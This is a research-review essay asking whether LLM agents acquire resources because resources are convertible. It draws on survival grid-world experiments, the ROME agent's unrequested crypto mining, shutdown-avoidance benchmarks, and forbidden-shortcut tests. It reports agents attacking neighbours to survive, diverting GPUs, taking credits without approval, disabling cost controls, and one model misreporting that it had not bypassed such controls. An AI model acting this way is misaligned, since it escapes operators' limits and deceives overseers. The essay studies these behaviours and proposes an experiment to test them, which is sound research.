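In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in charge of agents on a 30 by 30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. It gains 50 units when it finds an energy source, and dies if it runs out. It can also give energy away, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Nearly every action takes energy, so energy is a general-purpose resource in this world. The researchers told the models the rules but, in most of the experiments, gave them no goal.

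In one test, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. They repeated the test with an added sentence telling the models that they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, original prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
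| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Energy had the same uses for all eight models, so its convertibility cannot explain why three attacked and five did not. One of the five, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials under the original prompt.

The extra sentence did not change what energy could do either. The percentages come from only six trials per model and prompt, so GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the sentence made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's drop suggests a real survival instinct, because the model attacked less when survival was only part of a game. They trace such instincts to human writing, which they describe as full of reasoning about survival. That explanation is closer to imitation than to instrumental convergence, since the agents had no stated goal that energy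 would help them reach.

In another test, the agents did have a goal, to fetch treasure. When the route led through lethal poison, GPT-4o went ahead in 33 per cent of trials, down from 100 per cent. The usual instrumental argument is that an agent stays alive so that it can complete its task, which does not explain why an agent would abandon the task to stay alive.

One part of the study came close to varying what energy could be turned into. The researchers stopped agents from reproducing whenever the population reached 60, which removed one of the main uses of a large stock of energy. Once energy was plentiful and the population had reached this limit, the GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down, while the GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini result is what we would expect if agents had been gathering energy in order to reproduce. But the researchers did not run these two models without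 the limit, and whether agents explore doesn't show whether they are gathering energy.

### Computing power turned into cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more striking case from Alibaba's training of an agent model called ROME. The company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but then found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. Among other things, the agent had diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks did not require it.

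The agent turned computing power into something close to money, which seems to be just what Omohundro predicted. But the account of the incident omits how often the agent mined, who would have received the proceeds, and whether the agent ever tried to spend anything.

There is also no sign that cryptocurrency could have improved ROME's score in training. Much of that training consisted of programming tasks checked by automatic tests, so the money would have helped only if it could buy something that made the agent more likely to pass those tests.

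Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation. ROME learned from about a million public code repositories, and public code includes plenty of mining software, so the agent may have reproduced a familiar sequence of commands without any plan for the proceeds. This is a guess, and the published account doesn't show whether it is right. The incident shows that an agent can divert a convertible resource without being told to, but it doesn't show that the agent did so because the resource was convertible.

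### How often agents take more than they need

Many experiments on power-seeking do not measure resources. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers often measure how far a model evades human control or beats an opponent by illegitimate means, for example by sabotaging its own shutdown or cheating at chess.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used a benchmark of this kind called InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks cover topics such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and deception, but gathering resources is not one of its six categories. They gave the same tasks to an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training and counted the responses that contained instrumental reasoning of this sort:

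| Stage of training | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (the peak) | 46% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The benchmark tasks stayed the same throughout, so the changes came from the model's training, not from any change in what shutdown or copying could achieve. The height of the peak is uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the responses at that point. They agreed on 88 per cent of the final responses, so the decline by the end is better supported. Training might similarly change a model's tendency to gather resources, but this study cannot show whether it does.

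Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) measured resource acquisition in *SysAdmin*. Seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer on a total of 2,800 tasks. The researchers defined the minimum resources and permissions each task required, and an AI judge looked for anything beyond that. Unnecessary resource acquisition, which included hoarding and collecting data the task did not need, averaged 0.87 per cent and was highest for GPT-5-mini, at 3.7 per cent. These figures may be too high, because human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 cases in which the judge found power-seeking of any kind.

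The argument for convergent acquisition predicts a low rate on these tasks, which were closer to buying a stick of gum than to calculating as many decimals of pi as possible. This low rate is therefore not strong evidence against convergent acquisition. It does count against the idea that these models have a strong general habit of hoarding, like that of the agent that collected keys.

Azarm and colleagues found more power-seeking on tasks that took longer. The rate was 1.0 per cent when a model finished within 5 turns and 8.7 per cent when it took 16 to 20. This might mean that models seek more power when they are stuck, but in some cases Gemini 2.5 Pro had simply finished a task and started the next one on the list without waiting for instructions.

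### When a shortcut stops being useful

The best evidence that usefulness matters comes from a 2026 paper by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko. *Instrumental Choices* tested ten models on seven realistic tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the approval company policy requires. Other shortcuts include using an account with a larger allowance of computing time and overriding maintenance controls.

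Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs.

In two of the versions, the agent had the same assignment and the rules allowed the shortcut, but the shortcut helped to complete the task in only one. Agents used it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. This is hard to explain if the models valued credits or computing time for their own sake, since they were allowed to take them in both versions.

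The models' use of a forbidden shortcut also depended on what else they could do. It rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 when the official procedure could not succeed. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In a small follow-up, the researchers again blocked the official procedure, and the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the models had an accepted way to report the problem.

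The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled a cost control, later restored it, and then reported that it had avoided bypassing such controls. A model can misdescribe even what it has just done, so GPT-4o's prediction about what it would do in a maze is weak evidence of how it would act.

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is still far from a test of convertibility. It varies only whether a shortcut is useful for one task, so it cannot distinguish a resource with one use from a resource with a hundred. Some of the shortcuts have nothing to do with gathering resources. The scoring also records whether an agent took the shortcut, but not how much of a resource it acquired.

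In one logged run, GLM-5.1 faced a shortfall of 500 credits and transferred exactly 500. In another, Gemini 3 Flash ended with 580 credits to cover a shortfall of 80. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but reporting both amounts for every run would show how often agents stop when they have enough.

### A test that would isolate convertibility

A better experiment would keep an agent's goal fixed, vary only what a resource can be turned into, and measure how much of the resource the agent gathers. It would have to repeat this for several unrelated goals, because an agent that can already use a specialised resource does not need to convert it.

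Suppose there are 20 kinds of work, and each agent cares about only one of them. An agent has 100 turns, and in each turn it can either complete one piece of work or collect one token. Ten tokens buy a tool that doubles the agent's output, but each tool suits only one kind of work. An agent that can buy the right tool should collect 10 tokens and complete 180 pieces of work in the remaining 90 turns, instead of 100 pieces without the tool. The best number of tokens to collect is then:

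| What tokens can buy | Agent whose work suits tool 1 | Each of the other 19 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tool 1 only | 10 | 0 |
| Any tool | 10 | 10 |
| Any tool, after losing 40% of the tokens in exchange | 17 | 17 |
| Any tool, after losing 85% of the tokens in exchange | 0 | 0 |

If real agents followed this pattern, that would be good evidence that convertibility drives convergent acquisition. If they collected tokens that could buy nothing, we would need another explanation. Collecting each token takes a turn, which also avoids the problem of ties.

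A search found no experiments that vary what a resource can be turned into, although one may exist. Such an experiment would be cheap to run with current language models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole experiment would cost about $300.

In a second version, agents could learn what their work is only after they finish collecting. Tokens that buy only tool 1 would have a 1 in 20 chance of being useful. Collecting ten of them would lower an agent's expected output from 100 to 94.5, so the agent should collect none. If tokens could buy any tool, the agent should still collect ten.

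To check for imitation, the researchers could run the experiment twice, calling the tokens "money" in one run and giving them a meaningless name in the other. The rules would be identical, so if agents gathered more "money", the difference would be due to the word, not to what the tokens could buy.
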